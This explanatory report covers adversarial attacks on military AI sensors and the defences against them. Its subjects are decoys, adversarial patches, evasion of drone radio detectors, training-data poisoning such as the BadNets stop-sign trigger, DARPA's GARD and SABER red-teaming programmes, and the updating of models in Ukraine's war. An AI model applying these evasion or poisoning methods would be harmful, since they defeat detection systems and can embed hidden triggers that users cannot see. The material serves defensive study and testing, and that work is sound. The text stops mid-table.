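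"Fooled" here means that the model misclassified the vehicle. The model had no "no vehicle" category, so the test doesn't show that reflectors can hide one. A T-72 tank misclassified as an armoured personnel carrier is still a target, and the reflectors probably make it more conspicuous. The simulation also ignored radar waves that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. Any reflectors on the ground stay behind if the vehicle drives away.

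Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a radar-image model. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which bends radar images slightly in software, also leaves physical feasibility to future work. Armies have, however, long used corner reflectors as decoys to create false radar targets, which doesn't require access to a model.

To hide a target rather than have it misidentified, an attacker would have to weaken its radar echo. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) did this digitally by subtracting a computed pattern from ships in radar images. The detector then missed 41 per cent of the ships, up from 4 per cent. False alarms also rose, from about one in every 23 images to one per image, so the attack could draw attention to the area.

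They suggest that a jammer could produce the same effect by adding its own signal to the echoes. This would be extremely difficult, because to weaken an echo, the jammer's wave has to arrive with its peaks on the echo's troughs. If the two waves are equally strong, an error of more than a sixth of a wavelength makes the combined signal stronger than the original echo. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, that is 5 millimetres, and a ship at sea moves much more than that between pulses.

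### New frequencies, hopping and silence

A drone crew can often escape a radio detector by changing frequency, without knowing anything about the detector's model. The detectors that Gazit and colleagues attacked used a receiver that covered a 100-megahertz band around 2.45 gigahertz, so a drone transmitting at 1.2 gigahertz would not appear in their spectrograms. Retraining the model would not help unless the receiver also covered the new frequency.

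Moving a drone's signal slightly within the band is much less useful. Gazit and colleagues shifted their training recordings to random frequencies, so their detectors learned to recognise the signal wherever it appeared in the band. A model without such training might rely on the usual channel and miss the same signal a few megahertz away.

Hopping between frequencies breaks the transmission into short bursts. If a drone hops at random over 1,000 megahertz and the receiver covers 100 of them, the receiver picks up about one burst in ten. At 100 hops a second, the receiver still has a 99 per cent chance of picking up at least one burst within half a second. Hopping therefore does more to resist jamming than to hide the drone's presence. It could still prevent the model from recognising the type of drone, because the model may need several bursts, or a longer one, to do so.

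A model trained on known emitters can usually assign only the labels it was trained on, so when it receives a new type of radio signal, it may label an unfamiliar drone as a familiar one or as ordinary traffic. Shaya found something similar with radar images. When the training data included most vehicles at the test angle but not a few, the model's accuracy on those few was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when the data included no vehicles at that angle. The model mostly mislabelled those few as vehicles that the data did include at that angle.

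The mobile-network modem found in the V2U attack drone could cause the same confusion, because its transmissions would look much like a phone's. A simple alarm that reports any unexplained radio energy would catch some unfamiliar drones, but in a town it might go off almost constantly. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of anti-drone methods, names crowded radio bands as a problem for radio detection in the field.

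No radio detector, however well trained, can find a drone that transmits nothing, such as a fibre-optic drone or a V2U without a modem. A drone can also keep its transmitter off until the last part of the flight. If it starts transmitting 2 kilometres from its target and flies at 100 kilometres an hour, the defenders have 72 seconds to react. To detect it earlier, they need radar, microphones or cameras.

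## Making detectors harder to fool before an attack appears

A developer can strengthen a detector before an enemy paints stripes on its trucks or changes the sound of an exhaust. The developer can train the detector on attacks that no enemy has used yet, add a second sensor to check the first, and have the system pass doubtful reports to a person. Each measure has drawbacks on every flight, including the many flights on which the enemy tries nothing new.

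### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training fits a model to pictures that a program has altered to make that same model fail. For each batch of training pictures, the program computes a change that does as much damage as possible. The training step then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

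$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is the correct answer, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, and $L$ measures the model's error. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the developer allows, such as any pattern within a small square on the target. The model may still fail against changes outside that set.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *PBCAT* that a detector trained only on small patches did poorly against clothing patterns that are computed to fool detectors and cover most of the body. Doubling the size of the training patches made the detector less robust, perhaps because a large patch destroys too much of the object for the model to learn from what is left. *PBCAT* instead combines small patches at random positions on each object with a faint change to the whole picture, of at most 4 brightness levels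 out of 255. A detector trained this way reached an average precision of 60.2 per cent on people in one computed pattern, a gain of 29.7 per cent over earlier defences, and 56.4 per cent against a second pattern that looks like ordinary camouflage. The training had included neither pattern.

Computing the attacks can make training much slower. If each attack takes ten steps, every adjustment of the weights needs about eleven passes through the model instead of one. Li and colleagues save time by using a single calculation to update both the attack and the weights. They report that training then needs close to the usual amount of computation. The detector runs just as fast on the drone, because the finished model is no larger.

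The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is a bigger worry. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that every adversarial training scheme it reviewed for detectors lowered accuracy. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites drops of up to 20 per cent from adversarial training in general, and of 36 per cent for one method. *IPG* (2025) limits the loss by keeping half the training pictures clean, though one of its models still scored somewhat lower on clean pictures.

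Training on attacked examples doesn't always make a model less accurate when it isn't under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), it made a model that reads sensor signals from a particle accelerator 4.7 to 18.6 per cent more accurate under attack and 0.4 per cent more accurate without one. The training data were sparse, and the attacked examples probably helped simply by adding variety.

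Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on plain vehicles depends on how often the enemy uses patches. In an invented example, a detector finds 90 per cent of plain vehicles and 20 per cent of patched ones, and adversarial training changes these figures to 85 and 60 per cent. The trained detector finds more vehicles overall only if more than one in nine carries a patch. Since there is no public sign of computed patches on vehicles in Ukraine, a developer there could reasonably decide against adversarial training for now.

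### Random variation in place of computed attacks

Wang and colleagues got some of the same benefit without computing any attacks during training. They trained a car detector for a fixed camera above a street, using fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures. On each pass through the data, a program put a patch of random pixels on every car. It also blacked out everything outside the labelled boxes, so the model could not learn to recognise cars by their surroundings. Shaya's radar model had learned to recognise military vehicles that way.

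The model therefore had to learn to find a car with part of its roof hidden, so a computed patch in the same place removes less of the evidence the model uses. The last stage of training mixed the original pictures back in to keep the model from learning to treat anything that isn't black as a car.

The detector's confidence in unpatched cars stayed above 0.90. For cars with a computed roof patch, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and it also improved for printed patches. Whether even the largest gain is enough to detect a car depends on the starting score. With a detection threshold of 0.5, a rise from 0.3 to 0.62 would reveal the car, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.42 would not.

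This method takes little extra work because it reuses labels that the developer already has. Developers could go further and use an image editor, as Stein and colleagues did for camouflage, to generate pictures of vehicles with stripes, cages, nets and snow before any of these appear. Woo and Lee also recommend putting patches in realistic places during training, because a patch on the roof affects a detector differently from strips on the ground.

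More varied training isn't always better, because a small model on a drone can learn only a limited amount. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which, even after varied training, performance under attack remained 20 per cent below ordinary performance.

### Two sensors and one decoy

A plywood tank may fool an ordinary camera but not a thermal one, so a system can require both to agree before it reports a target. Suppose decoys fool each sensor 30 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, decoys fool both sensors

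$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

or 9 per cent of the time. Independence means that a decoy that has fooled the camera is no more likely than any other to fool the thermal sensor.

An enemy can break that assumption by building a decoy with a tank's outline, a heater where the engine would be, and a radio that transmits as a tank crew would. Suppose one decoy in five is a full imitation of this kind and fools each sensor 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are crude and fool each sensor 15 per cent of the time. The average for each sensor is still 30 per cent, but decoys now fool both sensors

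$$0.2\times0.9^2 + 0.8\times0.15^2 = 0.18$$

or 18 per cent of the time. Adding a third sensor, which listens for radio emissions, helps much less than the independent figures suggest.

| Sensors that must agree | Decoys accepted if failures are independent | One decoy in five is a full imitation | Every decoy is a full imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Two | 9% | 18% | 81% |
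| Three | 2.7% | 15% | 73% |

A developer who tests each sensor separately would measure 30 per cent in both of the first two cases. Only a test that shows the same decoys to all the sensors reveals the difference. Weather can also make the sensors fail together, since thick fog hides a vehicle from both kinds of camera.

Requiring both sensors to agree also makes vehicles easier to hide. If nets independently hide a real vehicle from each sensor 30 per cent of the time, a system that needs both reports misses 51 per cent of vehicles. A system that accepts either report misses only 9 per cent, but decoys that independently fool each sensor 30 per cent of the time fool it 51 per cent of the time. The owner has to decide whether missing a vehicle or reporting a decoy is worse.

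A second sensor adds weight, cost and power consumption to a drone, and the software has to align the data from both sensors. It also makes convincing decoys more expensive for the enemy, because they now need a heater and perhaps a transmitter.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Software can check whether an input is out of distribution before anyone relies on the detector's score. One common check compares the features the network calculates for a new picture with those of the training pictures. The software flags the picture if its features lie farther from the training features than those of 99 per cent of ordinary pictures. This threshold also flags 1 per cent of ordinary pictures, which would be 100 of the 10,000 tiles in the first section's example, and it might flag nearly every tile after the first snowfall.

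Another kind of check looks for answers that a tiny change could overturn. Suppose the score for "truck" exceeds the next-best score by a margin $m$, and that margin can shrink by at most $K$ for each unit of change to the picture. Then no change smaller than

$$\frac{m}{K}$$

can alter the answer. Many computed attacks change a picture just enough to flip the answer, so they leave a small margin, and the software can treat small margins as suspicious. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) develops a check based on margins and finds that adversarial training improves it. Ordinary pictures then tend to have larger margins, so the check can catch more attacks for the same number of false flags. The test used tiny pictures and faint changes spread across the whole image, so it says little about printed patches.

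Developers can also train a second network to tell attacked inputs from clean ones. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports that in a non-military test, such a network cut the attack success rate to about 5 to 8 per cent, lower than with adversarial training. But every input then has to pass through two models, and on a drone that processes 30 frames a second, both have to finish within 33 milliseconds.

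A flag is useful only if the system can do something sensible with it. In RACER, an off-road vehicle programme of the US military research agency DARPA, the software adjusts the vehicle's speed and path when conditions look unusual, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. An attack drone with a few minutes of battery left has fewer options. If it leaves flagged targets alone, a striped truck escapes just as if the detector had missed it, and if it attacks them anyway, the flag makes no difference. A good decoy may not raise a flag, because it closely resembles the real tanks in the training data.

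### A person for the doubtful cases

People and models make different mistakes. DARPA (2019) cites a stop sign that researchers altered so that a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though a person would have recognized it easily. A person can therefore act as another sensor, but not a fully independent one, since a good inflatable tank may fool both.

A system could save time by acting on high scores automatically and sending only medium ones to a person. The first section's invented figures show a problem with this. Suppose the person spends ten seconds on each report, confirms 90 per cent of real vehicles and rejects 95 per cent of false alarms.

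| What the person checks | Time | Vehicles accepted, of 10 | False alarms accepted | Share of accepted reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with a threshold of 0.5 | None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Scores from 0.5 to 0.8 | 15 minutes | 8.8 | 14.5 | 38% |
| All scores above 0.5 | 18 minutes | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |

Checking every report that scores 0.5 or higher takes only three minutes longer and removes most of the confident mistakes. It would probably help more against decoys, because an enemy builds a decoy to score highly, and it would otherwise go unchecked. The person still never sees the tenth vehicle, because it scores below 0.5. To find it, they would have to check another 401 reports with scores from 0.3 to 0.5, which would take 67 minutes.

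The 95 per cent is a guess, and it may be too high if Hoskins is right that operators tend to defer to the machine. A person also can't check anything on a drone whose video link the enemy has jammed.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence that stops every existing attack may fail as soon as the enemy learns how it works. Suppose a filter removes finely speckled areas from each picture before it reaches the detector. The filter would stop a speckled patch, but an attacker who knew about it would compute a smoother patch. Woo and Lee's digital results suggest that smoothing might even make the pattern more effective. Wang and colleagues note that attacks tailored to defences based on image compression have already broken them.

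*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 13 patch attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 images. Attacks adapted to a defence could substantially bypass it. Defences that used complex or random processing, or relied on properties common to all patches, resisted these attacks better. Randomness probably helps because the attacker must find one pattern that works against many versions of the defence.

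They also found that a defence's accuracy at finding patches is a poor guide to how well it protects the detector. A filter could find every patch and still be useless if it also erased the truck. The detector's average precision on the objects under attack is a better measure.

A weak test can make a fragile model look robust. Many detectors end with a step that converts their raw output into a score between 0 and 1. Near the ends of that range, the score barely responds to changes in the raw output (about 25 times less at 0.99 than at 0.5), so a program searching for a damaging pattern may stall even if the model is easy to fool. Wang and colleagues let their attacker skip this final step. They also tested two attackers, one with only a public model and similar training data, and one with the defended model itself. An army that expects the enemy to capture some of its drones intact should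 plan for the second attacker.

Adversarial training generally holds up better than a filter because there is no separate part to get around, but an attacker can still choose a change that the training left out. Randomised smoothing, one of the defences that come with a mathematical guarantee, runs the model on many noisy copies of each picture and combines the answers. Wang and colleagues consider it impractical for object detection because it takes thousands of runs per frame. At 30 frames a second, even 1,000 runs per frame would mean 30,000 runs a second. The guarantee covers only limited changes to pixel values, not patches.

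### GARD and SABER

DARPA created GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to develop defences against broad classes of attack, because existing defences mostly worked against specific attacks. The researchers' public releases, listed in DARPA's *GARD*, include Armory, a virtual testbed that runs defences through repeatable scenarios, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches in real scenes.

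DARPA's GARD programme was due to end in fiscal 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for it that year. Some of the tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise added to data.

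DARPA wrote in *SABER* that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to military systems "remain largely unknown". SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a 24-month programme to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack complete systems. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". SABER's red team can also tamper with the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. The programme covers jamming that makes the AI perform worse, but not ordinary radio jamming.

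Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, described two nine-month exercises. In the first, a red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The ground vehicle's sensors include ordinary and thermal cameras, radar, laser ranging and satellite navigation, so the exercise could show how well combined sensors resist a coordinated attack. Bastian wrote that no previous work had combined physical, electronic, cyber and AI-specific attacks in this way. The red team may also tamper with the software environment the model runs in, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

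The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

where $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, each put on a common scale. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1. Each exercise has four experiments, and the goals for the last three are scores 10, 20 and 40 per cent above the first.

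The score can rise even when the attacks do no more damage. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, so that $P$ is 0.6, and that $T$ and $C$ are both 0.5. With equal weights, $R$ is 1.88. If the team then learns to prepare the same attack in half the time, $R$ rises by 19 per cent to 2.22, although the vehicle still travels at 12 kilometres an hour. Faster preparation would matter in a war, but it doesn't mean the team has found a new weakness.

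DARPA awarded contracts in early 2026, including $3.9 million to BAE Systems to develop attack techniques and tools, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award of about $4.7 million, dated 1 February, without naming the recipient. Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract on 4 May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

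The plan allowed four months of preparation before the first exercise. If the schedule began on 1 February, the ground vehicle's first three experiments would have been due at the end of June, August and November 2026, and the drone exercise would begin in March 2027. DARPA and its contractors appear to have published no results as of early December 2026. Part of the programme is classified, so the most useful findings may stay secret.

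## How a sensing system is updated during a war, and where the process fails

An update begins when somebody notices that a detector is missing targets or reporting things that aren't there. Developers collect examples of what has changed, label them, retrain the model and test it. Somebody then has to approve the new version, deliver it to the field and check that it worked. The update cycle is the time between the first sighting of a new countermeasure and the installation of corrected software in the field.

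Delivering new software to units in the field can take longer than writing it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot air-defence system had a small clock error that grew the longer the system ran, so its radar searched for incoming missiles in slightly the wrong place. Israel reported the problem on 11 February, and the US Army released corrected software on 16 February. The software reached the battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, on 26 February, a day after an Iraqi missile that the battery never engaged killed 28 American soldiers.

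The US General Accounting Office published these dates in 1992. It found that the army had warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have cleared the error, so a more precise warning might have saved the soldiers even without the new software.

### Noticing a failure

False alarms are easy to notice because a person or a drone goes to look and finds nothing, but a missed target produces no report to check.

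Ukraine's Delta software runs a detector on more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. It finds 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. To calculate that share, somebody has to know about the targets the detector missed, and the ministry doesn't explain how it does. One way is to have people search some of the same footage without seeing the detector's reports. If the software finds $a$ targets, the people find $b$, and $c$ targets are on both lists, the total is roughly

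$$\frac{a\,b}{c}$$

If these numbers are 700, 500 and 350, the total is 1,000, so the software found 70 per cent and 150 targets escaped both searches. The estimate assumes that the software and the people miss targets independently. A net that hides trucks from both makes the estimated total too low, so the software seems better than it is.

A good countermeasure can also make people less likely to review the video, because a field of well-hidden trucks looks empty. According to CSIS, Delta's video-streaming system, Vezha, ranks streams by how much seems to be happening in them, so video of relatively empty fields gets less attention. Reviewing a random sample of low-ranked video would help, but small drops in the detection rate take many observations to notice. If a detector normally finds 70 per cent of targets, reviewers need about 15 targets for an 80 per cent chance of noticing a drop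 to 35 per cent, and about 170 for the same chance of noticing a drop to 60 per cent.

Attack drones are harder to learn from because they destroy themselves. The pilot's equipment can record only the video that arrived before the link failed. If jamming cuts the link and the software then steers the drone into a ditch, the developers never see why. Suppose 60 per cent of drones keep their link to the end, and the software hits its target on 80 per cent of those flights but only 50 per cent of the others. Developers who counted only the complete recordings would calculate a success rate of 80 per cent, when the true rate is 68 per cent. A second drone filming from a distance would show the misses, but not the attacking drone's own video or how its model scored the target.

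Crews can still tell engineers what they saw. Bondar found that private drone schools in Russia create direct feedback between operators and engineers and adapt faster than state-run training centres. A crew's complaint can start an investigation, but developers need data to retrain a model.

### Collecting examples

When a new type of drone appears, the team behind the Zvook microphones needs about a week to record enough of its sound to train the model, according to CSIS. The time needed to collect training data depends heavily on how often the new target appears, and also on how varied the examples are. Four hundred video frames of one striped truck, filmed in a single pass, are far less useful than one frame each of 400 trucks, because the model may learn the road and weather in that footage along with the stripes.

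A large collection of training footage can quickly lose much of its value. In 2022, the volunteers who later built Ukraine's Avengers platform trained their first models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. CSIS reports that those cameras and the models trained on their footage became less useful when Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine. The team switched to drone footage, which showed targets at different angles, resolutions and sizes.

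Most companies can't collect much combat footage themselves, so Ukraine gives them access to the military's. In January 2026 it launched Brave1 Dataroom with the American software company Palantir (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). Companies use it to train and test models, at first mainly for finding and intercepting drones in the air, which is the Ministry of Defence's priority. A separate platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry and aerial targets, mostly from Delta.

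On 27 November 2026, Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* reported that Ukraine would merge the Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs platforms. By then more than 130 companies were using the Dataroom and had developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, though that count doesn't show how many of the models ever flew. The merger should make it faster to turn combat video into updated software, but a single bad batch of data or break-in could then harm more companies.

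Allies have started to use the data too. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August that made it the first foreign country with access to Avengers Labs, according to the UK government. Denmark followed on 18 November, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that Britain was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform.

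The partners train models inside the platform and can't download the dataset. Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Because of the delay, British and Danish developers will probably get examples of a new countermeasure late. The Danish developers also have no direct access to the frames, so they may be unable to spot a plywood tank mislabelled as real.

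Developers need only some of the 5 million frames. CSIS reports that a drone manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its product's camera, resolution and flying height. This smaller set also takes less time to process.

### Labels, decoys and poisoned data

At 30 seconds a frame, labelling 5 million frames would take one person about 42,000 hours, or 23 years of full-time work. Volunteers and private companies helped the Avengers team, and CSIS says the team introduced common rules on things such as resolution and season so that everyone would label pictures the same way.

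Software can speed up labelling by drawing boxes around objects first and leaving people to correct them. But people correct a wrong box more readily than they notice a missing one. If the old model misses a truck under a new kind of net and the labeller doesn't notice, the truck goes into the training set as background. Retraining then teaches the model to miss the trucks that the update was meant to help it detect.

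Decoys cause the opposite error. If fifty pictures of the same inflatable tank are all labelled as real, the next model may give that design a high score wherever it appears. A few random mistakes among thousands of labels usually do little harm, because they don't share a pattern that the model could learn. Labellers can limit the damage from decoys by marking doubtful objects as unknown and leaving them out of training. If the developers also record where every picture came from, they can remove a whole batch when a later strike shows that the tank was a decoy.

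An enemy can poison a model by deliberately corrupting its training data. In The Cipher Brief, a former CIA official imagines an insider at a bank altering old lending records so that a loan-approval model turns down qualified applicants from certain neighbourhoods. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University did something similar to a model that reads American road signs. The model read ordinary stop signs correctly, but usually mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed-limit sign.

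A detector poisoned this way would pass ordinary tests because the test pictures wouldn't include the sticker. Gu and colleagues also found that the weakness partly survived when they retrained the model for another task. That matters for armies because many developers start from weights that others have published.

This attack is much harder on the battlefield. An enemy can choose what a drone films but usually can't choose the label, so the practical method is a decoy good enough to fool the labeller. Someone with access to the platform could change both the footage and the labels. Ukraine therefore bars companies whose owners or managers have Russian ties from using Avengers Labs, which makes a malicious insider less likely but doesn't rule one out. There seems to be no public evidence that either army has deliberately poisoned the other's training data.

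### Forgetting old targets

Retraining can take only a few hours. A graphics processor that handles 300 pictures a second would make 50 passes through 50,000 pictures in about 2.3 hours.

A model retrained only on new examples may get worse at recognising the old ones. It uses the same weights for every kind of target, and training adjusts them to reduce the error on the current pictures. If those pictures contain no missile launchers, training can ruin the model's ability to recognise launchers without raising that error. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that learned sums involving the number one, then lost most of them while learning sums involving two.

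An overall score can hide forgetting when the forgotten target is rare. The figures in this table are invented.

| Test pictures | Old version finds | New version finds |
|---|---|---|
| 700 plain trucks | 90% | 90% |
| 200 striped trucks | 40% | 80% |
| 100 missile launchers | 85% | 55% |
| All 1,000 | 79.5% | 84.5% |

The new version scores five points higher overall but misses 45 per cent of the launchers, which may be the most valuable targets on the list. The developers would need a separate score for each type of target to find this out.

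The usual remedy is to mix old pictures with the new ones. A company that trained on Avengers Labs can't take the old pictures home, so it would have to return to the platform for every update. Another method penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old targets. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new pictures, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value before the update, and $F_i$ measures how much recognition of the old targets depends on that weight. A large $\lambda$ helps the model keep recognizing old targets but makes new ones harder to learn.

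Ukraine's preference for small, specialised models probably helps here as well. The Avengers team and its partners build separate models for different sources, such as particular drones or satellites, so retraining one leaves the others unchanged.

### Threat libraries on aircraft

Air forces were updating sensors to handle new enemy signals long before neural networks. A radar-warning receiver on an aircraft measures the frequency, length and repetition rate of incoming pulses and compares them with a stored list of known radars, called a threat library. On the F-35 fighter, this library is part of a larger "mission data file". If an enemy radar isn't in the library, the receiver may report it as unknown or confuse it with a similar one.

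Air Combat Command's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes how the US Air Force detects emissions, analyses what they mean for aircraft and crews, reprograms the mission data file and sends it out. The steps are much like those for updating a detector, but an engineer can write a file entry from a few good recordings instead of thousands of labelled examples. Adding an entry also leaves the old ones unchanged, though it can cause confusion if entries overlap. If a friendly radar sends 2,000 to 2,100 pulses a second and a new enemy radar sends 2,050 to 2,200, a signal at 2,080 fits both.

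During the Cold War, an update could take weeks or months, because the recording had to travel to a laboratory and the fix had to travel back. The new commander of the air force's reprogramming wing wanted to send fixes within three hours of discovering a problem, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The wing had practised this in an exercise in January 2024. The exercise began with an emergency request to add a complex new emitter, according to Air Combat Command's *Rapid Raven 24-1*. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven* reported that the wing could update more than 30 air force systems within three hours instead of waiting for a quarterly update.

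Colonel Josh Koslov, who commanded the wing before then, told C4ISRNet that more than half of the 70 electronic-warfare systems it handles could be updated in three hours or less. The rest may take much longer. Breaking Defense reports that some older aircraft have decades-old electronics with their own data formats, which take extensive custom work to update.

Updates for the F-35 have been slower. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the United States rushed new files to Israel in a week to a week and a half, and officials said the programme still fell short of what it needed (Air Force Times, 2023). One file for a Marine Corps squadron included more than 100 intelligence updates. NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, reported that its team tested the file rigorously in a laboratory, then encrypted and packaged it (NAVAIR, 2024). The team also had to fix a problem with a throttle grip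 before releasing the file.

| System | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Delivering the finished fix to Dhahran | 10 days |
| Zvook microphones | Recording a new type of drone | About a week |
| F-35 files for Israel, 2023 | Rushing out updated files | 7 to 10 days |
| US Air Force electronic-warfare systems | Updating the system | 3 hours or less for over half of 70 systems |

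These times cover different steps, so they can't be used to rank the systems. No published time seems to cover the whole update cycle for a camera detector on a Ukrainian drone.

Full software upgrades can take longer. According to Gizmodo's *The F-35 Program Can’t Seem to Pull Off a Needed Software Update*, the Pentagon said that F-35s had received no new combat upgrades in the previous year. A neural network falls between a data file and a program. Its weights are a list of numbers that a technician can replace as easily as a threat library, but changing them can alter how the system responds to everything. The F-35 may eventually have both a threat library and a neural network. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that it had flown an F-35 with an AI model that identifies other aircraft and emitters on the pilot's display, independently of the existing system.

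### How much testing is enough

Developers need to test the model on pictures it has never trained on. CSIS reports that the Avengers team keeps a separate set of these. For a particular Russian tank, the set would include pictures of it in different colours and with camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. The test set needs updating too, because one assembled before anyone painted zebra stripes on a truck can't show whether the new version recognises a striped truck.

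The developers also have to test the version of the model that will run on the drone. To fit a model onto a drone's small computer, they often round its weights to fewer digits, which can push some scores below the threshold. A model that passed on the developers' own computers may therefore fail on the drone.

People disagree about how long an update should take. Those who want faster updates can point to Dhahran, where the soldiers died while a finished fix was in transit. Schuyler Moore made a similar point about retraining models to cope with the tyres on Russian bombers. General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, wanted crews to be able to reprogram "at the speed of relevance".

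People who want more testing worry that a hurried fix will miss other threats or select the wrong targets. A bad update can also spread quickly, as a civilian case showed. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bug in the company's automatic checking software had let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little more than an hour, but many of the computers could no longer start and download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

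The right amount of testing depends partly on how quickly the owner could notice and withdraw a bad version. Suppose an update would let a force find $g$ more targets a day. Testing it for $T$ days costs about $gT$ targets. If there is a probability $q$ that the update has a serious fault which the test would catch, and the fault would lose $h$ targets a day for $D$ days until somebody withdraws it, the test is worthwhile when

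$$q\,h\,D > g\,T$$

Suppose the update would find 20 more striped trucks a day but has a one in ten chance of a fault that would lose 60 other targets a day. If the owner could withdraw a bad version after two days, up to about 14 hours of testing would be worthwhile. If withdrawal took ten days, up to three days of testing would be worthwhile. Attack drones in crates at the front need longer tests than a server because they can't be returned to their old software in minutes, as a server can.

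This calculation treats every mistake as a lost target, which leaves out the worst mistakes. Finding more military trucks doesn't make up for killing the driver of a grain lorry. An army could instead set a limit on false alarms for civilian vehicles and reject any update that exceeds it, however many trucks it finds. Showing that the limit holds takes a large test. If a model raises no false alarms in $n$ independent pictures of civilian vehicles, its true rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about

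$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system raises no false alarms in a test of 300 pictures, its false-alarm rate could still be 1 per cent, or 20 false alarms a day on a road that carries 2,000 civilian vehicles. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 pictures with no false alarms. A computer that processes 300 pictures a second could run that test in under two minutes, provided somebody had already collected and labelled the pictures.

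Automatic tests on stored pictures add very little delay, so there is hardly ever a good reason to skip them. The main disagreement is over live trials, which take days but can reveal problems that stored pictures don't, such as a drone recognising a truck and then losing it in a turn. One compromise is to give the update to a few units first, which limits the harm from a bad version but makes most units wait longer for a good one.

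### When an update needs a new legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Ukraine, Britain and Denmark are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own rules require a legal review of the weapons it acquires.

Article 36 doesn't mention software. In 2006 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to review existing weapons after a modification that alters their function, as well as weapons that have passed a review and are later modified. Taken literally, this advice would cover every retrained model on an attack drone. A state that updated its drones every week would need weekly reviews, so in practice it would have to decide which changes require one.

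The 2023 edition of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select targets themselves and weapons that home in on a target chosen by an operator, such as drones with onboard target lock. If developers change a system after its operational testing, they must verify and test it again, including with a regression test, which checks that the change hasn't damaged something that used to work. The directive calls for automated tools whenever feasible.

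For some autonomous weapons, the directive also requires approval from senior officials. They must approve the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the system is fundamentally different from the one they approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this approval, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need, so American policy accepts part of the argument for speed.

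NATO's principles for the use of AI, adopted in 2021, are more general. They call for testing throughout a system's life but don't specify how much or how often.

None of these rules gives a number for how large a change has to be. The table shows how a lawyer might apply them to an attack drone that has already been approved.

| Change | Need for a new legal review |
|---|---|
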